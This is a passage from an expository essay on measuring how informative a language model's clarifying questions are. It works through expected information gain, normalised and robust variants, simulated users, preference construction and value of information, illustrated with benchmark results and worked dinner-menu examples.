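Here H(x) is the entropy of a yes/no answer that is yes with probability x, and ε is the chance that the Spotter answers wrongly, which Grand and colleagues set at 0.1. At that error rate, the most any question can gain is 0.53 bits, from an even split, as in the dinner guests example. A question whose correct answer is yes for a quarter of the boards gains 0.41 bits.

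| Captain | EIG per question | Share of ceiling | Questions that gain nothing | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.24 | 46% | 18.5% | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 56% | 14.6% | 14.1 |
| People | 0.35 | 66% | 2.8% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 89% | 0.2% | 8.0 |

People asked better questions than the two weaker models, mostly avoiding ones whose answer they could already work out. GPT-5, the only model of the three that reasons before it answers, did better than people. People's questions were still far from optimal. For example, one person asked whether there was a ship in the bottom left corner, which gained 0.12 bits.

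The Spotter's accuracy matters as much as the Captain's questions. Grand and colleagues tested 15 models on 931 questions that the human Captains had asked. Human Spotters had answered 92.5% of them correctly. GPT-4o-mini answered 52.5% correctly, and if its errors fell equally on yes and no, each of its answers would carry less than 0.002 bits of information. Its accuracy rose to 83% when it reasoned and wrote a short program to find the answer. Models did worse on questions that depend on the conversation, such as "is it in either row c or e?", where "it" refers to a ship from an earlier question. To keep such errors from affecting the scores for asking questions, Grand and colleagues had GPT-5 answer every model's questions with the help of code.

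The ceiling also depends on the assumed error rate. Grand and colleagues tried the same methods on *Guess Who?*, where the player has eight yes/no questions and one guess to identify one of 100 characters. The best version of GPT-4o averaged 0.506 bits a question and named the character in 90% of games. Eight questions at that average give 4.0 bits, but identifying one of 100 equally likely characters takes 6.6. If the answers had carried only 4.0 bits, no player could have been right more than about 73% of the time. The answers must therefore have been more informative than calculated, most likely because GPT-5 made fewer errors in answering than assumed. A wrong error rate changes the number of bits but not the ranking of the questions, because the same rate applies to all of them.

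### Dividing by the uncertainty that remains

Scoring questions against a fixed ceiling underrates those asked late in a game. When two candidates remain with probabilities of 90% and 10%, only 0.47 bits are left to gain. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses *normalised EIG*, which divides a question's EIG by the entropy of the belief before it is asked. A value of 0.25 means that the question is expected to remove a quarter of the remaining uncertainty.

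MT-InfoSeek, a suite of tests for models that must ask questions before they can answer, includes the game twenty questions. The questioner sees only the dialogue. After the game, a program replays it over a fixed list of candidates, lowers the probability of those that fit an answer badly, and scores each question by its expected information gain. The answerer can reply "pass" when neither yes nor no fits, and the program lowers a candidate's probability less for an unclear match than for a contradiction.

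Normalised EIG gives the same quality of split a higher score when fewer candidates remain. At the start of a game with 405 equally likely candidates, the entropy is 8.66 bits, so an even yes/no split scores 1/8.66 = 0.12. An even split scores 0.5 with four candidates left and 1 with two left. A model's average over a whole game therefore depends on how long it spent with a short list, as well as on how well it divided the list. Comparing two questions at the same point in the same game avoids this problem, because both EIGs are divided by the same entropy.

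Huang and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. At 200 points in recorded games, they paired the question one model had asked with a question another model proposed from the same dialogue. A graduate-level annotator saw the candidates and the earlier answers, but not the scores or the hidden target, and chose the question they judged would narrow the possibilities more. The annotator preferred the higher-scoring question in 153 of the 200 pairs (76.5%). Agreement was 86.5% where the annotator felt most confident and about 71% elsewhere.

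Chance would have given 50%, so the score tracks something a person can recognise. But only one person judged the pairs, and they were told to pick the question that narrows the list, which is what EIG is supposed to measure, so the check doesn't show that people would find the same questions helpful in other ways.

In the replays, uncertainty fell quickly at first for nearly all models and then levelled off. The fall has to slow as uncertainty approaches zero, but the weaker models stopped improving earlier and with more uncertainty left. Later questions were also less likely to have a clear yes-or-no answer for every remaining candidate. Once a game is down to a mug, a glass and a bowl, for instance, "Do people drink from it?" has no clear answer for the bowl. Huang and colleagues found that the probability on candidates for which the right answer would be "pass" rose during most models'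 games. Several stronger models still kept their accuracy while asking such questions, perhaps because they could learn something from a "pass".

These curves depend on the list used for scoring. For one of the two sets of targets, the list has 188 candidates for 200 targets, so it seems to be missing some of the true answers. In games where the answer is missing, low entropy would mean that the program had settled on the wrong object.

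### Questions that invite a free answer

Yes/no questions make gain easy to bound, but people often ask questions such as "What is it made of?" If the target could be any of eight equally common materials, that question could gain 3 bits. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) lets a model ask almost any question. The model has 50 turns to identify an everyday object without a list of candidates. A second model answers in free text, and a third blocks questions such as "What is the object?" Each setting included one game for each of 858 objects.

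Llama 3.3 70B found 32% of the objects when it could ask only yes/no questions and 39% when it could ask anything. The difference was small because only 6% of its questions were open-ended even when it could ask anything. It often made a series of near-identical guesses, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. When the prompt banned two questions of the same type in a row, its success rate rose to 80%. When the prompt required open-ended questions except when guessing the object, the rate rose to 97%, and the average successful game fell from 23 questions to 8. GPT-4o improved from 64% to 99% under such rules, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 74% to 87%.

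Scoring these questions is harder because there are no fixed answers and no list to shorten. Hutson and colleagues propose two measures, both of realised gain. One uses ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a knife is used for cutting". A program starts with every object in the database and finds the concepts closest in meaning to the answer. It keeps any object linked to at least one of those concepts, and the gain is the drop in log₂ of the number of objects. Because one link is enough, an answer that mentions metal and sharpness keeps every object that is either metal or sharp, so a more detailed answer can score lower.

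The other measure, called Bayesian, assigns probabilities to concepts rather than objects. A language model reads each question and answer and lists the concepts they support, such as "metal", with a score for each. The program multiplies each concept's probability by e raised to its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The information gain is the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones.

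Suppose the belief gives "metal" and "kitchen appliance" a probability of 1/2 each, and an answer supports "metal" with a score of 0.9. The probabilities become 0.71 and 0.29, for a gain of 0.13 bits. Now suppose the answer instead supports "sharp", a concept that has not come up before, with the same score. The published formula gives a new concept a weight of e^0.9 = 2.46, compared with 1 for the two old concepts together, so "sharp" gets a probability of 0.71. The formula replaces its old probability of zero with 10⁻¹² to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the gain 27 bits.

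The published measure mostly reflects how much an answer adds in new concepts, and only slightly how far it narrows the search. Raising one concept's probability also lowers the others', which it shouldn't, since a kitchen appliance can be both metal and sharp.

The measure still predicted how long games lasted. An increase of one standard deviation in the Bayesian gain was associated with games 43% shorter, compared with 19% for the ConceptNet measure. Hutson and colleagues also applied the Bayesian measure to 160 games played by four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper. The rank correlation between average gain and game length was −0.95 for those two and −0.90 for the other two, stronger than for any model.

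Part of this link may be automatic. Early questions probably raise more new concepts than late ones, so a short game would have a higher average gain even if its questions were no better. The two successful prompts are more convincing evidence. Open-ended questions scored higher than yes/no questions on the Bayesian measure, and gain dropped when a model kept asking questions of one type. Prompting Llama to act on either finding greatly raised its success rate. Hutson and colleagues call the evidence for a general measure of informativeness preliminary.

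### Better questions and better use of the answers

If a model can't use what it learns, improving its questions may not help. Grand and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the Captain's play with calculation. One change was to have the model propose up to ten questions and ask the one with the highest EIG. Another was to always fire at the square most likely to contain a ship, according to the sampled boards. A third was to ask a question only if the best shot afterwards was expected to have a higher chance of hitting than the best shot now, even after discounting the later chance by 5%.

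The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and a perfect game scores 1.

| Captain | Llama-4-Scout: EIG | Targeting | GPT-4o: EIG | Targeting | GPT-5: EIG | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Questions chosen by EIG | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Shots calculated | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
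| Both | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Both, and decides when to ask | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.78 | – | – |

Choosing questions by EIG almost doubled the expected information from each of Llama's questions but barely improved its targeting. Calculating the shots improved it far more, even with Llama's original questions. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the most likely square scored 0.61, about the same as people who asked eight questions a game. Once the shots were calculated, choosing questions by EIG raised Llama's score by a further 0.06 and GPT-4o's by 0.03. GPT-5 hardly benefited from either change, and Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already do something equivalent.

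(The abstract of the paper puts the largest gain in EIG, 0.227 bits, beside a figure of 94.2% of the ceiling. The gain is Llama's, and it took Llama to 88%. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are the models that reached about 94%.)

With all three changes, Llama beat the human players in 82% of comparisons on the same board and beat GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. The calculation needs a program that generates valid boards. This is easy to write for Battleship, but there is no ready equivalent for a person's preferences.

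In *Guess Who?*, better questions alone raised Llama's success rate from 30% to 45% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 73%. Adding a calculated guess brought these rates to 72% and 90%. Better questions may have helped on their own here because a model can check a character's listed traits against the answers more easily than it can work out what eight answers imply about a grid of ships.

In MT-InfoSeek's game of twenty questions, models that asked better questions generally found more targets, but some whose questions had similar normalised EIG differed substantially in accuracy. To test the final guess separately, Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogues and asked each to name the target. Stronger models identified it more often. The CA-BED murder mysteries gave a similar result.

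### Stopping too early and asking in the wrong order

Scoring each question also doesn't measure whether a model asked enough questions. MT-InfoSeek's other tasks test this with problems in logic, mathematics, gene regulation and medicine. Each problem leaves out some facts, and the researchers know the smallest number of facts that will always settle the answer. For example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Telling all four apart can take three facts: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers, though having gills is enough to identify the shark.

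On the logic problems, models hardly ever claimed that nothing was missing, but they underestimated how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model identified the exact pair of facts it needed in more than 40% of cases, or the exact three in more than 20%. Telling the models the correct number helped only a little.

During the conversations, models often stopped before they had enough information to determine the answer. Huang and colleagues record this separately from whether the final answer was right, because a model can guess correctly. On MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters got 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete description alone. MT-InfoSeek limits the benefit of such guesses by posing each problem several times, each time with a different hidden answer.

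A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking questions. On logic problems with two or three missing facts, 12 of 14 models collected enough information at nearly the same rate, within five percentage points, whether the first question asked for a needed fact or only the second did. Persistence mattered more as problems got harder. Across models, the correlation between the number of turns and collecting enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66 as more facts were missing.

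EIG can be misleading when facts matter only in combination, as with Ana's and Ben's dishes, because it may give a necessary question a score of 0 bits. Evaluators can avoid this problem by checking whether the collected facts settle the answer, but only if they know in advance which facts are sufficient.

In the medical task, the order of the questions also matters. Huang and colleagues took 59 diagnostic flowcharts from clinical textbooks and guidelines and hid the last few findings on each path. In pelvic pain, for example, whether the pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. Models that asked for the right findings in the wrong order gave fewer correct recommendations, even when they eventually collected every finding they needed. The effect was larger when more findings were missing and there were more irrelevant ones to choose from.

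An exact Bayesian would hold the same belief by that point regardless of order, because the findings are the same. The total information gain would also be the same, so it can't be used to detect the problem. One explanation is that models interpret a finding differently depending on when they receive it. Another is that models unfamiliar with a flowchart tend to both ask out of order and misread the result. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the flowcharts included in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, but order still mattered, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. However, a model could also make both mistakes because it loses its place in the flowchart.

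## Whose uncertainty the score measures

An exact Bayesian and a language model can receive the same answers and end up with different beliefs, as happened with the medical flowcharts. Each belief has its own entropy, so the information gain from a question depends on whose belief one measures. BED-LLM and OPEN use the questioner's own belief, while Pedrozo et al. and Huang et al. use a list of candidates kept outside the questioner. Neither approach measures whether the true target became more probable.

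### A question that people misread

Suppose an assistant is planning a trip for someone who wants either rest or adventure, and gives each goal a probability of 1/2. It asks "Would you like an active holiday?" and expects the answer to match the goal 90% of the time. The EIG is 0.53 bits, the same as for the dinner guests who answered wrongly one time in ten. But people interpret "active" differently, and their answers actually match their goals only half the time.

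Whatever the person says, the assistant then assigns a probability of 0.9 to one of the goals, and half the time that goal is the wrong one. Its entropy still falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the realised gain is 0.53 bits, as predicted.

The *log score* exposes the problem. It is log₂ of the probability that the belief gives to the true goal. It starts at log₂ 0.5 = −1, rises by 0.85 if the answer happens to be right, and falls by 2.32 if it is wrong. The average change is

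1/2 × 0.85 − 1/2 × 2.32 = −0.74 bits.

EIG equals the average change in the log score when people answer as the model expects, but the two figures differ when people answer otherwise. In the table, the share of answers that match the goal varies, while the assistant always assumes it is 90%.

| Answers that match the goal | Gain the assistant computes | Gain under the correct answer model | Average change in log score |
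|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0 | −0.74 |

If fewer than about 73% of answers match, the assistant would do better not to ask. A more overconfident assistant, one that expected 99% of answers to match, would rate higher by its own measure because it would compute a gain of 0.92 bits, but it would lose 2.33 bits on average when people answered at random.

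### What each scorer can detect

A questioner that scores itself can rule out questions it believes are redundant or irrelevant, and it can notice when answers come in proportions it didn't expect. Neither ability helps here, because yes and no are equally common, as the assistant predicted. GUIDE's track record for each kind of question wouldn't help either, since every answer reduces the entropy. Asking the same question again in different words would reveal more. If each answer independently matched the goal 90% of the time, the two answers would agree 82% of the time, whereas coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. One disagreement proves little about one person, so the test would need to compare agreement rates across many people.

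An outside evaluator with its own candidates can catch a questioner that has forgotten an answer or left a hypothesis off its list, and it puts several models on the same scale. But it has an answer model too, and if that model also assumes 90%, the holiday question will score 0.53 bits. The score also doesn't measure what the questioner concluded, so a model can score well and still lose, as Qwen3-8B did in the city games. Human agreement with the evaluator is only somewhat reassuring, because the annotator who checked normalised EIG saw the same list of candidates.

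Only the log score of the true target would show that the holiday question does harm. This score needs many conversations, because even a good question sometimes gets a misleading answer. It also depends on both the question and the belief update, so a model that asks good questions but reasons badly gets a poor score that doesn't show which part failed. The larger difficulty is that researchers need to know the true target. In a guessing game, it is the hidden object. For preferences, they have to use a substitute, usually a later choice by the same person or a simulated user with a written profile.

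### Choosing questions with a wrong model

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if the real data come from a process that it doesn't describe. EIG is especially sensitive to misspecification because it uses the answer model twice, once to predict the answers and once to work out what belief each answer would produce.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the problem as a game. The experimenter chooses a design, and an opponent called "nature" then chooses how the data really arise, so as to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. Nature has to stay within a fixed KL distance of the experimenter's model, since otherwise it could make every experiment worthless. The experimenter looks for the design with the best worst case. The solution is a robust version of EIG with a setting α between 0 and 1, together with a more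 cautious rule for revising beliefs:

P(hypothesis | answer) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(answer | hypothesis)^α

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to 1. When α = 1, this is Bayes' rule and the score is ordinary EIG. A lower α gives each answer less weight, and as α approaches 0, every question's score approaches zero.

With α at 1/2, the holiday question has a robust score of 0.32 bits. The worst case behind that score is a person whose answers match the goal 75% of the time, so the assistant puts 0.75 on the favoured goal after an answer instead of 0.9. If people actually answer at random, the log score falls by 0.21 bits on average instead of 0.74. If they answer as reliably as the assistant first assumed, it rises by 0.43 instead of 0.53. That seems a good trade, though the score still falls if answers are random, because random answers are further from the model than this α allows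 for. Only α = 0 would remove that loss entirely, and the assistant would then have no reason to ask anything.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method in simulations where the data were more erratic than the model assumed. The calculated gains were larger under ordinary EIG than under the robust score, but they call that comparison self-referential because ordinary EIG assumes the model is true. The beliefs under ordinary EIG were also overconfident. Ranges meant to contain the true value with a given probability contained it much less often. In a simulated A/B test, which compares the success rates of two options, designs chosen by ordinary EIG had an average error of 0.106, barely better than the 0.109 of random designs. With α at 0.115, the error fell to 0.071. In a regression problem, it fell only from 0.257 to 0.247.

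Too much caution also did harm. At an α of 0.011, the error in the A/B test rose to 0.120, higher than with ordinary EIG. The experimenter has to choose α before seeing the data, and Abdulsamad and colleagues describe this choice as a subjective judgement about how far to trust the model.

Two other papers propose robust scores. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) takes the worst case over small changes to the prior only. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the Bayesian update with one based on a loss function, and reports that this performs on par with the standard method when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, notes that sensitivity to wrong inputs has received much less attention in experimental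 design than in Bayesian statistics as a whole.

All this protects against moderate errors in the probabilities. It wouldn't have helped the dinner assistant with its vegetarian guest, because a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero under the cautious rule too. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes scoring an experiment by how well it can detect that the model is wrong, which may be more useful in that case. Its examples are a spring system and an F-16 aircraft. In a conversation, a reworded question might serve the same purpose.

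### Simulated users and people

A simulated user might never reveal the problem with "active". If it runs on a language model similar to the questioner, it will probably read the word the same way, so its answers will match its assigned goal and the log score will rise. Choudhury and colleagues' mixed pairs reduce this risk but don't remove it.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real preferences unusually directly. The study brought back 530 people from 52 countries who, two years earlier, had described and rated what they wanted from AI models. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which and then ranked them. GPT-4o simulated each participant, using their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave.

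| Source of the ranking | Agreement with the person's ranking (Kendall's τ) | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings in the same session | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, shown the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. A τ of 0.11 means that the simulator put about 55% of pairs of models in the same order as the person did, compared with 50% by chance. People also agreed only moderately with themselves when they gave ratings instead of a ranking (first row).

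Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or higher. So simulated users may be adequate for finding which of several systems people generally like, if the differences are large. But GPT-4o still swapped the top two models when it ranked the people's own conversations. EIG is about what an answer reveals about one person, and the simulation was weak for individuals. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

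More information about the person doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave a language model each participant's answers to over 500 questions and compared its predictions with that person's new answers in 19 studies, covering 164 outcomes. Average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match. A version given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, one given nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The full set of answers helped to tell people apart, but the correlation between predicted and actual answers was only 0.20, compared with 0.15 from demographics alone.

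If a simulated user's answers follow mostly from age, politics and education, a few questions about those will seem to reveal nearly everything about the user, but they would reveal much less about a real person. The usual remedies, raising the sampling temperature or adding a backstory, can cause the opposite error and make a question seem to reveal too little. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that either remedy makes each simulated person answer more randomly. Simulated people treated in these ways changed their opinions about twice as much over ten days as real people did.

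Preferences about design show a similar gap. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), the distribution of simulated answers differed from the human one for 53% of answers, and many of the reasons given read like general guidelines. The simulations did not capture why some wordings of the same message appealed to people more than others.

Studies of whole tasks also find that simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative and lacked realistic ambiguity, which raised the success rates of the systems under test. However, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from a simulated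 result wouldn't correct the bias.

### Preferences that form in answering

So far there has been a true goal, even if the questioner misjudged it. Some psychologists doubt that there always is one. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct a preference while being asked about it, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar.

His main evidence is the *preference reversal*. In a study that he and Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. One offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. When asked to choose, about half the gamblers took each bet. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the one with the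 large prize, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

Because 87% is almost the same as 88%, knowing which bet a gambler had chosen barely helped to predict which one they would price higher, even though a designer might treat choosing and pricing as two ways to measure the same preference. An assistant that asked for a choice would often conclude that someone prefers safe bets, and one that asked for prices would nearly always conclude the opposite, yet each could report a large information gain.

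Economists tried hard to eliminate the reversals, using real stakes and even running the sessions themselves, but the reversals largely persisted. They disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic's explanation is that the form of the question directs attention. People asked for a price think about the amounts of money, while people asked to choose look for the option that is better on the most important attribute. This explanation predicts fewer reversals when the prizes aren't money, and the rate fell from 41% to 24% when they were things like cinema passes.

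Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), accepts that people construct preferences but thinks the evidence has been overstated. He argues that people find it hard to judge an attribute in absolute terms, so they rely on whatever comparison is available, and that some of the best-known experiments used rather unusual tasks. The two bets fit that description, since most people don't have a settled opinion on them. His reply to commentators, *regarding inherent preferences*, suggests that how much someone will like liquorice is largely determined before the first taste, even if context can hide it. *Preference construction and preference stability*, one of the commentaries, answers that stable preferences are compatible with construction, and that context can affect how much people enjoy something as well as how much they expect to enjoy it.

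Some recent evidence suggests that these preferences are stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half made edits when offered the chance, mostly small ones. I expect that seeing their own words again somewhat inflated agreement.

 

Answers can also be stable over time without being consistent across kinds of question. Slovic reports that some people kept to their reversed choices and prices even when this let the experimenters take money from them repeatedly. If asked the same two questions again, they would have given the same two answers, but no single preference would have explained both.

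If Simonson is right about most everyday preferences, EIG is still usable but needs a better answer model. That model should predict how a question's wording affects the answer, as it would any other source of error. The target also needs a more exact definition. An assistant that will later choose for someone should try to predict their choices, and it can treat the prices they put on the options as weaker evidence.

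If Slovic is right, even the log score can mislead, because it does not distinguish between a preference that a question reveals and one that it creates. Suppose a traveller has never considered whether she prefers trains or coaches. The assistant asks, she picks one more or less at random, and she sticks to it when she books. The assistant gave each option a probability of 1/2 before the question and now predicts her booking perfectly. The gain is 1 bit by the questioner's measure, the evaluator's measure and the log score. It would be the same on all three if she had preferred trains all her life.

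An experiment could separate the two cases by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question and comparing their later choices. If the groups choose differently, the questions influenced the choices. In OPEN's test, participants chose their articles after five minutes of questions, so some of the improvement in prediction could in principle have come from people staying consistent with what they had just said. This effect may well be small for a topic as familiar as news.

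Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who design surveys about what the public would pay to protect the environment should act like architects, who help people build a value they can defend, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one that already exists. On this view, a good question might raise a consideration that leaves the person less sure than before, and EIG cannot count that in the question's favor.

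### How the choice of model changes the topics

If questions help form preferences, it matters which subjects a questioner raises. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (October 2026), De Lima and Yang examined how much the choice of subject depends on the language model. They gave 11 models short arguments on controversial topics, asked whether each argument was worth pursuing for a stated purpose, and used the probability each model gave to "Yes" as its score. The models often disagreed. For most pairs of models, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.6.

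De Lima and Yang then simulated 100-step interviews about a person's views. At each step, a program offered seven possible views, and the interviewer pursued the one that its model scored highest. Only the model differed between interviewers. Phi-4-mini covered 23 topics on average and Qwen2.5-14B covered 45, while random selection covered 33. Offering more or fewer views at each step changed these numbers but not the order of the three models tested this way.

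These scores can stay high for something the questioner already knows, so they are not information gains. Qwen2.5-14B scored views that closely resembled confirmed ones at 0.89 on average when it could see the earlier answers and 0.90 when it couldn't. The earlier answers made a difference only when the model was told in the prompt that repeated information was less valuable, in which case they lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.26. Even then, some smaller models' scores hardly changed.

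The simulated respondent confirmed each view with probability 1/2, regardless of the view and of its own earlier answers, and the interviewers never wrote out a question. The differences in coverage therefore come from the models' scores, not from how people respond. It would take an experiment with people to find out whether someone interviewed by Phi-4-mini would end up with different opinions from someone interviewed by Qwen.

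## When an informative question is not a useful one

An assistant can waste its questions even when its belief and answer model are correct, because an answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the assistant does next. The question about nuts had the lowest EIG of the four original questions for the dinner guest, although a mistake about nuts would do the most harm.

### The value of information

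Decision theorists score a question by how much the answer should improve the decision that follows. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed this measure, the *value of information*, in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Howard's *Information value theory* (1966) showed how to put a number on reducing any uncertainty by considering the economic stakes together with the probabilities. The definition is

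value of information = sum over answers of P(answer) × V(belief after the answer) − V(belief now)

Here V(belief) is the expected utility of the best available action under that belief, and utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person.

Suppose the restaurant offers two menus. The house menu contains nuts but no pork or dairy, and is worth 10 points to guests with profiles A, B and C and −90 to those with profile D. The plain menu is worth 8 to everyone. If the assistant asks nothing, the house menu has an expected value of 7/8 × 10 − 1/8 × 90 = −2.5 points, so the assistant orders the plain menu and gets 8.

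If the assistant first asks about nuts, seven guests in eight say no and get the house menu, worth 10 points. The rest get the plain menu, worth 8. The average is 9.75, so the question is worth 1.75 points more than giving everyone the plain menu. "Do you dislike dairy?" also gets a yes from one guest in eight, so it has the same expected information gain. But a guest who says no could still be allergic to nuts, so the assistant has to stay with the plain menu. Only a yes helps, and it adds 2 points, so the question is worth 1/8 × 2 = 0.25 points.

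| Question | Profiles that say yes | EIG (bits) | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you eat everything? | A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Is there a food you dislike? | B, C | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Do you dislike pork? | B | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Do you dislike dairy? | C | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Are you allergic to nuts? | D | 0.54 | 1.75 |

No information could be worth more than 1.75 here, because an assistant that knew the guest's profile would also average 9.75. If the guest answers no to the nut question, 1.38 bits of uncertainty remain about whether the profile is A, B or C. An assistant that chooses questions by EIG would next ask whether the guest eats everything, which has an expected gain of 0.99 bits. But no further question has any value, because the house menu is the best choice for all three profiles.

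The nut question is valuable because it lets seven guests in eight have a menu worth 2 points more. It adds no protection against allergic reactions, since the plain menu already prevents them. The question would still be worth 1.75 whether the house menu were worth −10 or −900 to an allergic guest. But if the plain menu were worth 9.9, the question would be worth less than 0.1.

### How far the two scores can diverge

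The most informative question can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best available question. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves this for programs that choose which computation to run before they return a decision. The argument applies directly to questions if they take the place of computations.

Suppose the assistant has to settle two unrelated things. The guest is equally likely to prefer red or blue napkins, and there is a 1/8 probability that they need a wheelchair-accessible table. The assistant loses ε if it gets the napkins wrong and 1 if it gets the table wrong. Asking about napkins gains 1 bit and reduces the expected loss by ε/2, because a guess would be wrong half the time. Asking about the table gains only 0.54 bits but reduces the expected loss by 1/8. The napkin question is therefore worth 4ε times as much as the table question.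 That is 4% if ε is 0.01, and it approaches 0 as ε does.

Everything in this example's target is relevant, since the assistant needs both facts to make the best arrangements. EIG fails here because it measures how uncertain each fact is but not how serious an error about it would be.

In the other direction there is a limit. Tuisov also proves that a question with very little information can't be worth much:

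value ≤ L × √(EIG / 2)

L is the largest possible loss, and EIG is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The bound is loose. In the dinner example, the worst mistake loses 98 points, the difference between −90 and 8. The nut question has an EIG of 0.54 bits, or 0.38 nats, so the bound allows it a value of up to 42.5 points, but its actual value is 1.75. The bound still guarantees that a question with zero EIG is worth nothing if the assistant has to decide straight after the answer.

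### Questions that are better for every decision

Sometimes one question is at least as useful as another, whatever the decision. Suppose the assistant could ask "Which do you avoid: pork, dairy, nuts or nothing?" From the answer, it could work out what the guest would have said to any of the yes/no questions, so none of those could be more useful.

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this. One question is at least as valuable as another, whatever the asker's beliefs and utilities, exactly when adding noise to the first question's answers can reproduce the second's. For instance, a question that guests always answer correctly is better than the same question when they get one answer in ten wrong, because flipping a tenth of the correct answers at random would produce the unreliable ones.

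EIG never contradicts Blackwell's ordering, since noise can't make an answer more informative. But a higher EIG doesn't show that a question is better in Blackwell's sense, and the ordering leaves most pairs of questions unranked, including any two of the yes/no questions in the table above. Knowing whether the guest eats everything may not tell you whether the guest is allergic to nuts, and vice versa. For any two of those questions, the first would be more valuable for some choices of dinner and the second for others.

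A system can discard a question without knowing any utilities if another question is better for every purpose and takes the person no more effort to answer. To choose among the remaining questions, it needs either utilities or a substitute such as EIG.

### Reasons to keep using information gain

Value of information requires a utility for every combination of action and hypothesis. Few guests could say that a menu is worth 8 points to them, so the designer usually sets the numbers. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) made a correct guess worth 1 when a model had to identify one of 100 animals and 10 when it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases. Its method asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. None of those alternatives used EIG, so the experiment can't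 show whether value of information selects better questions than EIG does. The tenfold difference in stakes is also an assumption. EIG doesn't require utilities, but it implicitly assumes that every bit is equally useful.

That implicit assumption is more reasonable when nobody knows how the information will be used. An assistant that orders only tonight's dinner has little use for the guest's views on dairy. If it will also order breakfasts, cakes and a cheese board over the next year, the dairy question could be more useful than the nut question. In principle, one could average a question's value over every future decision, but a general assistant would mostly have to guess what those decisions will be.

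EIG is exactly the value of information for one task, in which the assistant states a probability for each profile and is scored by the log of the probability it gave the true one. Its best strategy is to report its actual belief, and if its answer model is right, a question raises the log score of that belief by the EIG on average. Tuisov proves this in general form. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a model to ask questions, based on how much the clarification raises a log probability.

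EIG can also credit a useful first question that has no value by itself. In the menu example, the house menu is the better choice only if the probability of a nut allergy is below 2%. If guests answer the nut question wrongly one time in five, a no lowers that probability from 12.5% to 3.4%, and the assistant still orders the plain menu, so the question is worth nothing on its own, although it gains 0.13 bits. If the assistant could ask twice and the errors were independent, two noes would lower the probability to 0.9%, and the pair of questions would be worth 0.63 points. An assistant that chose questions by value and looked only one question ahead would never ask the first one, but planning further ahead solves this too.

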